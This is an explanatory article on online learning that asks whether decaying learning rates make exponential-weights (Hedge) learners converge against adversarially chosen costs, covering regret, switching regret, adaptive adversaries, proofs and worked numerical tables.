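# Do decaying learning rates guarantee convergence when costs change and an adversary chooses them?

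## What does the learner do, and what would count as convergence?

Online learning, a part of machine learning and game theory, studies decisions made one after another, where the result of each arrives before the next is due. Two examples from Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2026) are an investor who spreads money over the same stocks every morning and reads all the closing prices every evening, and a spam filter whose opponents keep rewriting their messages to get past it. Ordinary statistics assumes that tomorrow's data will come from the same source as today's, but online learning does not. Researchers have proved that simple methods do almost as well as the best fixed choice would have done, even in the harshest version of the problem, where an opponent picks the outcomes to hurt the learner.

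In many of these methods, the learner keeps a running total of each option's past costs and favours the options with the lowest totals. The learning rate sets how strongly it favours them, and learners commonly lower this rate over the rounds. Whether this guarantees convergence when costs change and an adversary chooses them depends on what "convergence" means, and researchers use the word for four different things. A rate that falls at the right speed guarantees one of them against every adversary. The other three need further assumptions, and one of those three is impossible for any method unless something limits how much the world changes.

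### The repeated game

The learner chooses among K options in each of T rounds. At the start of round t, it fixes a probability p(t,i) for each option i. The adversary, meaning whoever sets the costs, fixes a cost c(t,i) between 0 and 1 for each option. The learner then draws one option according to its probabilities, incurs that option's cost, and sees the costs of all K. Its expected cost for the round is the sum of p(t,i) × c(t,i) over the options. This is the full-information version of the game. Under bandit feedback, which is harder, the learner sees only the cost of the option it drew. Many papers call the options "experts" and the game "prediction with expert advice".

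The random draw matters because no rule without randomness can do well, as Hartline (2026) briefly proves in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. The adversary can work out which option such a rule will take next, assign it a cost of 1 and assign the others a cost of 0. The learner's total cost over T rounds is then T, while at least one option was taken in no more than half the rounds and so would have cost at most T/2. If the learner draws at random, the adversary can't know the draw in advance, even if it knows the probabilities.

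Write L(t,i) for the score of option i after t rounds, that is c(1,i) + … + c(t,i). Exponential weights, also called Hedge, is the rule

p(t,i) = exp(−η_t × L(t−1,i)) / [exp(−η_t × L(t−1,1)) + … + exp(−η_t × L(t−1,K))],

where η_t is the learning rate in round t. Seldin traces it to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. The denominator is there only to make the probabilities add up to 1. What drives the choice is the gap between scores: an option that is ahead of another by a gap g is exp(η_t × g) times as likely. At a rate of zero the learner ignores the scores and spreads its probability evenly. At a very high rate it puts nearly everything on the current leader. Gao and Pavel (2018), in *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games*, describe the same dial by its reciprocal, which they call the temperature.

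### A small case by hand

In one example, two learners choose among the same three options. Option A costs 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Option B costs 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards. Option C costs 1/2 in every round. One learner uses a constant learning rate of 0.2, and the other uses a constant rate of 3.

Before round 2 the scores are 1, 0 and ½. At rate 3 the weights are exp(−3) = 0.05, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1.5) = 0.22, which sum to 1.27. Dividing each weight by that sum gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.79 and 0.18. At rate 0.2 the same scores give 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way, with rounding.

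| Round | Costs of A, B, C | Scores before the round | Probabilities at rate 0.2 | Probabilities at rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 | 0, 1, ½ | 1, 0, ½ | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.04, 0.79, 0.18 |
| 3 | 0, 1, ½ | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 4 | 0, 1, ½ | 1, 2, 1½ | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.79, 0.04, 0.18 |
| 5 | 0, 1, ½ | 1, 3, 2 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.95, 0.00, 0.05 |

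After a single round, the high-rate learner shifts most of its probability to B, just as B becomes the worse choice. Its average cost in round 2 is 0.87, against 0.53 for the low-rate learner. Its probability of choosing B then falls from 0.79 to 0.04 within two rounds, and after four rounds the two learners have exactly the same total cost, 2.00. By round 5 the high-rate learner chooses A almost every time and has an average cost of 0.03, while the low-rate learner is still close to an even spread and has an average cost of 0.43. If A's cost stays low, the high-rate learner does much better from then on, but if A and B swap again, it incurs a cost of nearly 1 in that round because almost all its probability is on A.

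Hartline suggests comparing two extreme inputs, here with two options. If one option always costs 0 and the other always costs 1, a learner with a small constant rate η incurs a total cost of about (ln 2)/η before it has moved to the option that costs 0. If the costs instead alternate between (0,1) and (1,0), starting with (0,1), then after every odd round the learner leans slightly towards the option that just cost 0, and that option costs 1 in the next round. The learner therefore incurs about η/4 more cost per pair of rounds than it would by staying with one option, or about ηT/8 more over T rounds.

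Over 10,000 rounds, a learner with a rate of 0.1 loses about 7 on the steady input and 125 on the alternating one. With a rate of 0.01, it loses about 70 and 12.5. The two losses balance near a rate of 0.024, at just under 30 each. For a game of T rounds, the balancing rate is proportional to 1/√T, so the rate should be lower in longer games. A learner that does not know how long the game will last can't compute this rate in advance. The obvious remedy is to start high and lower the rate as the rounds pass, for instance as 1/√t.

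### Where "score-based" comes from

"Score" is a term from the literature on learning in games, where several players adjust their play to one another over many rounds. *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2013) splits learning into an assessment stage, in which each player updates a performance score for every action, and a choice stage, in which a smooth rule turns the scores into probabilities. The same process can be written as an equation for the scores, which the paper calls "score-based", or as an equation for the probabilities. The scores may discount the past, so that old payoffs count for less than recent ones. Without discounting, each score is the running total of payoffs.

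*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) has players add up their payoffs into score vectors and pass these through a "choice map". *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) still uses "score vector" for the past performance of each strategy, with exponential weights as the standard special case. Both papers total payoffs, so higher scores are better. Totaling costs instead would make lower scores better, but this is only a difference in convention, since a payoff can be written as 1 minus a cost.

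The meaning of "score-based learning rate" is less settled, and the phrase has two natural readings. In one, the learner applies the rate to scores. Seldin's version of Hedge takes a list of rates η_1 ≥ η_2 ≥ … as input and multiplies each option's whole score by the current rate. In *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) instead multiply each new payoff by that round's rate before adding it to the score. The two forms are the same while the rate is constant but differ once it falls. Boone and Mertikopoulos use rates proportional to 1 over the round number raised to a power between 0 and 1. Such a rate is clock-based, meaning it can be written down before the game starts.

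In the other reading, the learner computes the rate from the scores, for example as 1 divided by the square root of the lowest score so far. The rate then stays high, and the learner commits quickly, as long as some option has had almost no cost, and it drops once every option has accumulated a high cost. This data-dependent rate can't be known until the costs are in, and an adversary can influence it, which isn't possible with a rate that depends only on the round number. A theorem about one kind of rate need not hold for the other.

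### Regret, and two sorts of adversary

No learner can promise a low total cost, because the adversary may charge 1 for everything. The usual yardstick is therefore a comparison. Regret is the learner's total cost minus the total cost of the best single option in hindsight:

R_T = (the learner's total cost over T rounds) − (the smallest of the scores L(T,1), …, L(T,K)).

With exponential weights, the first term is normally the learner's expected cost over its random draws. Regret can be negative, because a learner that switches options at lucky moments may beat every fixed choice.

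*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that chooses the whole sequence of costs in advance, and an adaptive adversary as one that chooses each day's costs at the start of that day and may take the learner's past picks into account. With full information, the distinction hardly affects how large the regret can get. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) gives a worst-case regret of order √(T ln K) for every type of adversary it considers, and exponential weights achieves it in each case. This is because the learner's probabilities depend only on past costs, not on which options it happened to draw, so a bound that holds for every sequence of costs holds however the adversary chose them.

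Regret means something different when the adversary adapts to the learner. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that regret compares the learner with an option it never played, using costs that the adversary set in response to what the learner did play. Had the learner played the other option, it might have faced different costs. The paper describes a learner that finds an action that always makes the adversary set every option's cost to 1 in the next round. By repeating that action, the learner keeps its total regret below a constant, even though it incurs a cost of 1 in every round after it first plays the action.

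They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's total cost with the total it would have had if it had played the best fixed option from the start and the adversary had reacted to those choices. No learner can keep policy regret small against an unrestricted adaptive adversary. To prove this, they take an option y that the learner has probability p > 0 of choosing first. The adversary sets every option's cost to 0 in round 1. From then on, it sets every cost to 1 if the learner chose y first, and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected total cost over T rounds is about pT, while always playing some other option would have given a total of 0. Ordinary regret in this game is exactly zero because all options have the same cost in each round.

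The learner can avoid this problem if the adversary has a bounded memory, so that its costs depend only on the learner's last few choices. The learner plays in batches longer than that memory, repeating one option throughout each batch and updating on the batch's average cost. Arora and colleagues show that this turns an ordinary regret bound of order √T into a policy regret bound of order T^(2/3). *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. That seems right, though it matters for an investor large enough to move prices and not for one too small to do so.

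So far the comparator has been fixed. Switching regret is the learner's total cost minus that of a comparator that may change option during the game, usually at most S times. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by dividing the T rounds into consecutive stretches and adding up the ordinary regret within each. The learner does not know where the stretches begin and end. With no switches allowed, switching regret is the same as ordinary regret. At the other extreme, the comparator takes the lowest-cost option in every round, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting regret worst-case dynamic regret.

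### Four meanings of convergence

Saying that a learner of this sort "converges" may mean that its regret per round, R_T/T, goes to zero as T grows, which researchers call vanishing regret or no-regret learning. It may instead mean that the probabilities p(t,i) hardly move after some point, or that the learner tracks a best option that changes, so that its switching regret per round also goes to zero. Where several learners face one another and each sets part of the others' costs, it may mean that they reach an equilibrium, a state in which none of them could gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

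A game with two options and deterministic costs shows that a learner's regret can vanish without the learner converging to anything.

The costs are (0,1) for one round, (1,0) for two, (0,1) for four, (1,0) for eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The learner uses exponential weights with η_t = 1/√t. A block that starts in round t lasts t rounds, and at its start the two options' total costs differ by about t/3. The table shows the learner at the start of successive blocks.

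| Round t | Option ahead | Its lead in total cost | Probability of option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 1 | 11 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 2 | 21 | 0.07 |
| 128 | 1 | 43 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 2 | 85 | 0.005 |
| 512 | 1 | 171 | 0.9995 |

The swings get wider as the learning rate gets smaller. By round 512 the rate is down to 0.044, but it multiplies a lead of 171, and the product, 7.6, pushes the probability almost to 1. The product grows like √t/3, so the learner never settles. It keeps moving almost all its probability from one option to the other and back, over longer and longer stretches.

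Its regret per round vanishes all the same. At the start of a block the learner is on the option that was ahead, and that option now costs 1. The learner pays, but so does the leader, whose score is exactly the benchmark that regret uses. After about a third of the block the two scores draw level. The other option then takes the lead, the learner moves across, and for the remaining two thirds both the learner and the new leader pay almost nothing. The learner's payments differ noticeably from the leader's only during the order of √t rounds on either side of the crossing, when the scores are too close for it to have made up its mind. Since the blocks double in length, these stretches add up to order √T over the whole game, and the regret per round falls like 1/√T. (That a rate of order 1/√t achieves this on every sequence of costs is a general theorem.)

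On these costs, no rule can both settle and have vanishing regret. Suppose that the probability of option 1 approaches some limit p. At the end of a long block in which option 1 had zero cost, option 1 has a total cost of about T/3 and option 2 about 2T/3, so the learner's regret is about (1−p)T/3. At the end of the next block the roles reverse, and its regret is about pT/3. Since at least one of p and 1−p is one half or more, the regret keeps returning to about T/6 or more. Even in the mildest case, where the learner settles on an even split, its total cost at the end of each long block is about T/2, while the better option's is about T/3. Settling would be a mistake here because the swings in the learner's probabilities keep its regret low.

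Growing runs of this kind can occur without a planning adversary. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a small game in which two players use fictitious play, meaning that each always makes the best reply to everything the other has done so far. This is roughly how a score-based learner with a very high rate behaves. As *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) recounts, play cycles through the same combinations in runs whose lengths grow exponentially. After 100,000 rounds of a simulation in that paper, one player had used its three strategies with frequencies of about 0.31, 0.60 and 0.09, far from the equilibrium frequencies. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that later work found the cycle in Shapley's game surprisingly robust.

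In a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' time-averaged strategies approach equilibrium if both players' regret per round vanishes. Cai and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by the total amount the two could still gain by deviating from those averages, and show that it equals the sum of their regrets divided by T. The strategies used in each round need not approach equilibrium, and for many standard methods they cycle or behave chaotically. Convergence of the current strategies themselves is a stronger property, called last-iterate convergence.

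Outside such games the link is weaker still. If every player's regret vanishes, the long-run frequencies of joint play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have done better by committing in advance to one fixed option. This still allows irrational play. Boone and Mertikopoulos cite an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which the players have negative regret at all times but only ever play strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some alternative beats whatever the others do.

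### Why no learner can follow a coin

Tracking fails for a more basic reason, which is that the learner must fix its probabilities before it sees the costs. Suppose there are two options, and in every round the adversary tosses a fair coin to decide which one costs 1 and which costs 0. Whatever probabilities the learner chooses, its expected cost is 1/2 per round, so every learner, with any rate and any rule, has an expected cost of T/2 over T rounds. A comparator that may switch freely picks the option that costs 0 every time. The expected switching regret is therefore T/2, or 1/2 per round, and this per-round average does not fall as T grows.

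The adversary can do this without watching the learner. Averaged over all possible sequences of tosses, a given learner's expected cost is T/2, so its expected cost is at least T/2 on at least one sequence. An oblivious adversary who knows the learner's rule can choose that sequence before the game begins.

The same coin causes very little ordinary regret, because the best fixed option also has a total cost of about T/2. With two options, luck lowers the better one's expected cost by only about 0.4 × √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected cost is 5,000 for the learner, about 4,960 for the better option and zero for the free switcher. The learner's regret is therefore about 40 against the better option and 5,000 against the free switcher. Seldin notes that with a large number K of options, the best fixed option's advantage grows to about √(½ × T ln K), which is still negligible per round.

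Tossing the coin less often makes the switching regret per round vanish only if the number of changes becomes a vanishing fraction of the rounds. Suppose the adversary tosses it once every ten rounds and keeps the costs fixed in between. A learner that sees all the costs can move to the zero-cost option after the first round of each stretch, but its expected cost in that first round is still 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds its expected cost is at least 500, while the comparator has zero cost and switches fewer than 1,000 times. The loss is smaller than when the coin is tossed every round, but it is still proportional to T.

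Tracking guarantees therefore always depend on how much the comparator moves, often measured by the number of switches, S. When the learner picks a point in a continuous space instead of one of K options, the usual measure is the path length P_T, the total distance the comparator travels from round to round. Wang and colleagues give √(T(1+P_T)) as the best possible order of regret for general convex costs. In *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) also penalize the learner for each move and reach the same order. They prove that when moves are penalized, a learner cannot improve on this order even if it sees each round's costs before choosing. In the coin game, the lowest-cost option changes about every other round, so P_T and the bound both grow in proportion to T.

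## How fast may the learning rate fall?

Exponential weights has vanishing regret against every adversary if its rate falls at the right speed, and one inequality gives the limits on that speed. It applies to the total-score form of the rule, in which the learner multiplies each option's whole score by the current rate, and it needs rates that never rise, so that η_1 ≥ η_2 ≥ η_3 and so on. For every sequence of costs between 0 and 1, and at every round T,

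R_T ≤ (ln K)/η_T + (η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T)/8.

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, attribute this version to Chernov and Zhdanov (2010). The term (ln K)/η_T accounts for regret from committing slowly, because the learner starts with equal probability on every option and the leader needs a lead of roughly (ln K)/η before it has most of the probability. The sum of the rates, divided by 8, accounts for regret from reacting to differences that later reverse. The adversary may change the costs as often as it likes, but the inequality compares the learner only with the best single option, so it does not bound switching regret.

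### The proof

The proof replaces the learner's expected cost with a slightly smaller quantity that is easy to add up. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, call this the mix loss. In round t it is

m_t = −(1/η_t) × ln[p(t,1) × exp(−η_t × c(t,1)) + … + p(t,K) × exp(−η_t × c(t,K))].

The mix loss is a kind of average of the round's costs that gives extra weight to the low ones. With two equally likely options that have costs of 0 and 1, the expected cost is 0.5. The mix loss is 0.380 at a learning rate of 1 and 0.4875 at a rate of 0.1.

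The expected cost never exceeds the mix loss by more than η_t/8. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds ln E[exp(sX)] above by s × E[X] + s²/8 for every s and any random number X between 0 and 1. The difference ln E[exp(sX)] − s × E[X] and its slope are both zero at s = 0, and its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution. That variance is at most 1/4 because X lies between 0 and 1, so integrating twice gives at most s²/8. Taking X to be the cost of the option drawn, setting s = −η_t and dividing by −η_t gives the η_t/8 bound. In the example, the expected cost exceeds the mix loss by 0.120 at a rate of 1, where the bound is 0.125, and by almost exactly the bound of 0.0125 at a rate of 0.1.

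Next, the mix losses add up neatly. Define the soft minimum of the scores after t rounds, at rate η, as

G(η,t) = −(1/η) × ln[(exp(−η × L(t,1)) + … + exp(−η × L(t,K)))/K].

The learner's probabilities are proportional to exp(−η_t × L(t−1,i)), so the bracket in the mix loss equals the sum of exp(−η_t × L(t,i)) over the options divided by the sum of exp(−η_t × L(t−1,i)). Taking logarithms gives m_t = G(η_t,t) − G(η_t,t−1). If the rate is a constant η, the intermediate terms cancel and the mix losses sum to G(η,T). The best option contributes one of the K terms in G(η,T), so G(η,T) is at most the best option's score plus (ln K)/η. Adding η/8 for each round gives a regret of at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

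With a falling rate, the terms no longer cancel exactly, because round t−1 adds G(η_{t−1},t−1) and round t subtracts G(η_t,t−1), which has the same scores but a different rate. De Rooij and colleagues resolve this with a lemma from Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2005), which relies on the soft minimum rising as the rate falls. For two options with scores of 0 and 10, the soft minimum is 0.69 at a rate of 1, 3.80 at a rate of 0.1, and close to the plain average of 5 when the rate is near zero. Round t therefore subtracts at least as much as round t−1 added, so the mix losses sum to at most G(η_T,T). This is at most the best score plus (ln K)/η_T, which completes the proof.

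Only this last step needs rates that never rise, since the gap of η_t/8 holds in each round separately, whatever the other rates are. Without that requirement, regret can grow linearly. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and the rate is 0.1/√t in odd rounds and 10/√t in even rounds. The adversary lets A build a lead of about √t and then keeps it near that size. In odd rounds it assigns a cost of 1 to B and 0 to A. The lead times the rate is only about 0.1, so the learner splits its probability almost evenly and its expected cost is about 0.48. In even rounds the adversary assigns a cost of 1 to A and 0 to B. The lead times the rate is now about 10, so the learner puts almost all its probability on A and its expected cost is about 1. Over each pair of rounds, the learner's cost is about 1.48 and A's is 1, so regret grows by about 0.24 per round, even though the rate tends to zero and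 is always within a factor of 10 of 1/√t.

The same idea applies far beyond exponential weights. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (McMahan, 2014) analyzes methods that choose the point with the lowest total past cost plus a penalty, which can change during the game. Exponential weights is one of these methods. Its penalty is smallest at the even spread and is multiplied by 1/η_t, so the penalty grows as the rate falls. McMahan requires every addition to the penalty to be non-negative. His bound then holds at every round and has the same two parts as the inequality above: the final penalty at the comparator and a sum of small terms, one for each round.

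### Too slow and too fast

Dividing the inequality by T shows that regret per round is at most (ln K)/(T × η_T) plus one eighth of the average rate. This bound goes to zero if the average rate goes to zero and T × η_T grows without limit. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which runs exponential weights inside a method for finding the best policy in an unknown environment, likewise assumes that rates never rise and that their average goes to zero. It then uses a rate of the form t^(−a).

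For that family, with a between 0 and 1, the bound is about (ln K) × T^a + T^(1−a)/(8(1−a)), which is of order T^a + T^(1−a). Raising a increases the first power and decreases the second, and they are equal at a = 1/2. The table gives the bound on regret per round for K = 10.

| Rounds | η_t = t^(−1/4) | η_t = t^(−1/2) | η_t = t^(−3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0053 | 0.0026 | 0.073 |
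| 100,000,000 | 0.0017 | 0.00026 | 0.023 |

All three rates work eventually. At 10,000 rounds, the slowly decaying t^(−1/4) gives the smallest bound, because t^(−1/2) without a factor for the number of options is slightly too low for ten options. By a million rounds, t^(−1/2) gives the smallest bound, and its advantage keeps growing.

A rate of c/t is outside the range, because T × η_T stays at c. It fails even when option A costs 0 and option B costs 1 in every round. Before round t, A leads by t−1, and multiplying this by c/t gives a number just below c. The learner's probability of choosing B therefore falls towards 1/(1+e^c) but stays above it. With c = 1 this limit is 0.27, so the learner's total loss is about 2,700 after 10,000 rounds. A larger c makes the loss smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With c = 5 the limit is 0.0067, and the loss is about 67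 after 10,000 rounds and 6,700 after a million. The lead can grow by at most 1 per round, and a rate that falls like 1/t cancels that growth. With η_t = 1/√t the product of rate and lead grows like √t, and the learner's total loss on these costs is about 2.2 however long the game lasts.

A rate can meet both conditions and still give a nearly useless guarantee. With η_t = (ln t)/t, the product T × η_T is ln T, which grows without limit, but so slowly that with ten options the bound is still 0.17 per round after a million rounds.

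On costs that alternate between (0,1) and (1,0), a constant rate η adds about η/8 to the regret per round, as Hartline's comparison showed. The proof's bound also allows η/8 per round, so it is nearly tight on this input. De Rooij and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinite rate, which means always choosing the current leader. They give one option costs of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and the other 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, .... From the second round on, the leader is always the option about to cost 1, so the regret is about T/2.

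For rates that never rise, these two inputs show that both conditions are necessary. If the rates do not tend to zero, they stay above some positive η, and alternating costs hurt the learner at least as much as they would at the constant rate η. If T × η_T is below some number c for infinitely many T, then in the T rounds after each such T, the rate in round t is at most 2c/t, and the steady costs make the learner put at least 1/(1+e^(2c)) of its weight on the bad option. In both cases the regret per round does not go to zero.

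### The best rate and what it costs

The bound grows most slowly with T when the learning rate falls as 1/√t, and including the number of options, K, in the rate improves the constant. With η_t = 2√(ln K/t), each of the two parts of the bound is at most ½√(T ln K), because the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is less than 2√T. Regret is therefore at most √(T ln K) at every T. For K = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is 152, or 0.015 per round. With a million options, it rises only to 372.

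A learner that knows T can use the constant rate √(8 ln K/T), which is 0.043 in this example and gives a bound of √(½ × T ln K), or 107. The falling rate starts at 3.03, passes 0.043 at the halfway point and ends at 0.030. Luo and Schapire (2013), in *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon*, describe a learner using the falling rate as always pretending that the current round is the last one. They add that this trick fails for some other methods, including the exactly optimal strategy in the game of known length.

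A sharper analysis cannot in general bring 152 down to 107 for this schedule, because the bound is already exact for two options. Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020) show this in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging* by joining the two simple inputs end to end. The costs alternate until about √T × ln T rounds before the end, after which one option costs 1 in every round and the other costs 0. The learner loses about ½√(T ln 2) by overreacting in the alternating part. The rate is low by the final stretch, so the learner loses another ½√(T ln 2) before it moves to the better option. The two losses add up to the full bound. Fang and colleagues conclude that no rate of the form c/√t does better.

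When fair coins set the costs, the best of K options beats every learner, whatever its method, by about √(½ × T ln K) on average, for large K. This is because each option's total has a standard deviation of √T/2, and the lowest of K independent totals is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations below the mean. The result matches the upper bound for a learner that knows T, so when K and T are both large, no method can improve on exponential weights with the right constant rate. For K = 10, the lowest total is on average only 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so at T = 10,000 every learner's average regret with these costs is about 77, compared with guarantees of 107 and 152.

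That leaves some room when there are few options. *Numerical solution of a PDE arising from prediction with expert advice* (2024) notes that exponential weights is optimal only in the limit as the numbers of options and rounds both grow, not for any fixed number of options. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) collects the exact values of worst-case regret for small K, which the table gives as multiples of √T.

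| Options | Best possible, T known | Exponential weights, T known | Best possible at every round | Exponential weights at every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.53 | at most 0.74 | open | at most 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.83 | open | at most 1.18 |

The entry of 0.40 comes from Thomas Cover, who in 1967 solved the game with two options and a known T. His method was slow to run for costs between 0 and 1. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives a fast method whose regret is at most √(T/2π) + 1.3.

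The entry of 0.65 is the main result of Harvey and colleagues. It is half of 1.3069, a constant already known from the study of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. With two options, an anytime guarantee raises the regret by a factor of about 1.6, from 0.40√t to 0.65√t. Luo and Schapire had shown earlier that the factor must be at least √2. The regret is larger because the adversary can choose when to stop the game. An unscored warm-up period doesn't help the learner, since Harvey and colleagues prove that the adversary can push the regret back up to about 0.65√t after a warm-up of any length.

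With many options, a learner that doesn't know T may be able to match the best guarantee for one that does. For large K, the best anytime constant is somewhere between √(½ ln K), the known-T constant, and √(ln K). *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (Harvey, Liaw and Portella, 2022) doesn't determine where, but it gives evidence for the lower end. It constructs a learner that attains the known-T constant at all times in a continuous-time version of the game, where the options' totals are independent Brownian motions. Many existing lower bounds come from independent random costs, so those bounds can't show that an anytime guarantee is harder to give. Proving that the known-T constant is attainable against all adversaries would need a further argument.

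Exactly optimal play for a fixed number of options also looks complicated. In *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, Calder and Drenska (2026) prove that with six or more options, no adversary strategy that depends only on the options' current ranking is optimal in every position, whether the length of the game is fixed or random. This result does not change the order of the regret, √(T ln K), which the simple rate 2√(ln K/t) already achieves.

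### Restarting instead of decaying

The doubling trick is an older way to manage without knowing T. The learner plays in blocks of one round, then two, four, eight, and so on, treating each block's length as if it were T. It forgets all its scores before each new block and uses the constant rate that suits the block's length.

Regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets within the blocks, because the best option in each block does at least as well there as the best option overall. Each block's bound is √2 times the previous one, so the total is at most √2/(√2−1) ≈ 3.41 times the bound for a known T. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) does the same calculation for a method whose regret grows like T^(2/3) and gets a factor of 2.71. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, the blocks' bounds add up to about 290, compared with a bound of 152 for the falling rate.

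The method turns almost any algorithm built for a known T into an anytime one, but it throws information away. A learner that has spent 4,095 rounds finding out that option A is best goes back to weighting all options equally in round 4,096. Harvey and colleagues call this wasteful, and *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* gives the loss of past data as its reason for using a falling rate. The waste is clearest on easy data, where Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that restarting leads to regret of order √T, as does a constant rate tuned to a known T, while regret under the falling rate stops growing.

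### When the adversary reacts to the learner

The bound holds for each sequence of costs, so it also holds against an adaptive adversary. This includes the adversary in Luo and Schapire's version of the game, which sees the learner's past and current probabilities before setting the costs.

That guarantee is about expected cost, with each option's cost weighted by its probability. A learner that draws one option per round may incur more or less than that. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random errors can stray from zero, its actual cost over 10,000 rounds exceeds the weighted cost by more than 152 with a probability of at most 1 in 100. This holds as long as the adversary doesn't know the current draw. If it does, it can make the learner incur a cost of 1 in every round, whatever the learning rate.

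A subtler exception arises when the adversary sees the earlier draws and may also decide when the game ends. It can wait until the learner has a run of bad luck and stop there. Harvey and colleagues show in their paper on two experts that such an adversary can force a regret of order √(T × ln ln T), slightly more than √T. They note that seeing the earlier draws gives the adversary no extra power in a game of fixed length.

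The meaning of the result changes more. As the example from Arora and colleagues showed, a learner can have low regret even when its own choices have made every option worse, and this can happen with exponential weights too. Suppose option A costs 0 and option B costs 0.1 until the learner's probability of choosing A first exceeds 0.9. From that round on, both cost 1. With η_t = 2√(ln 2/t), the learner crosses the threshold in round 177. Its regret up to then is less than 4 and never rises again, because the two options cost the same afterwards. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's total cost is more than 9,800, although its regret per round is below 0.0004. A player that always chose B would never have triggered the change, and its total cost would have been 1,000.

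## Does it matter where the rate enters the update?

Exponential weights has its √T regret guarantee when the learner keeps each option's total cost and multiplies that total by the current rate. Many programs instead store one weight per option, multiply it by exp(−η_t × c(t,i)) after round t, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. When the rate falls, this version can have regret proportional to the number of rounds.

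Written out, the probabilities in round t are as follows.

Total-score form: p(t,i) is proportional to exp(−η_t × [c(1,i) + … + c(t−1,i)]).

Step-by-step form: p(t,i) is proportional to exp(−[η_1 × c(1,i) + … + η_{t−1} × c(t−1,i)]).

If the rate is constant, it factors out of the second sum and the two formulas agree. If the rate falls, the step-by-step form weights each cost by the rate in the round when it arrived. With η_t = 1/√t, a cost of 1 counts as 1 in round 1 and as 0.01 in round 10,000, so a cost in round 1 counts as much as a hundred costs of the same size around round 10,000. The total-score form weights all past costs equally.

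Fang and colleagues note that shuffling the earlier costs changes the step-by-step learner's next choice but not the total-score learner's. They also recall that Nesterov introduced the total-score form in 2009 because he was dissatisfied with methods whose falling step sizes give less and less weight to new information. McMahan distinguishes the two forms by what a program stores. A step-by-step program stores only its current point, here the probabilities, while a total-score program stores a running sum and computes the point from it.

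### Ten thousand rounds

Suppose there are two options, A and B, and η_t = 1/√t. A costs 0 and B costs 1 for the first 2,500 rounds, and the costs swap for the remaining 7,500. B is better overall, with a total cost of 2,500 against 7,500 for A.

| Round | Total costs of A and B before the round | Probability of B, total-score form | Probability of B, step-by-step form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,501 | 0 and 2,500 | 2 × 10^(−22) | 2 × 10^(−43) |
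| 5,001 | 2,500 and 2,500 | 0.50 | 2 × 10^(−25) |
| 7,501 | 5,000 and 2,500 | almost 1 | 10^(−11) |
| 9,857 | 7,356 and 2,500 | almost 1 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 7,499 and 2,500 | almost 1 | 0.81 |

The total-score learner moves to B after 5,000 rounds, when the two totals become equal. Its total cost is about 2,504, so its regret is about 4. The general bound on its regret is about 94, which is 100 × ln 2 (69.3) plus an eighth of the sum of the rates (24.8).

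The step-by-step learner takes almost twice as long to move to B. The rates of the first 2,500 rounds add up to 98.5, so by then A's weight is e^98.5 times B's. Each later round reduces that exponent by 0.02 at first and 0.01 near the end, so the two weights don't become equal until 7,356 rounds later. The learner's total cost is about 7,337 and its regret about 4,837, nearly half the number of rounds.

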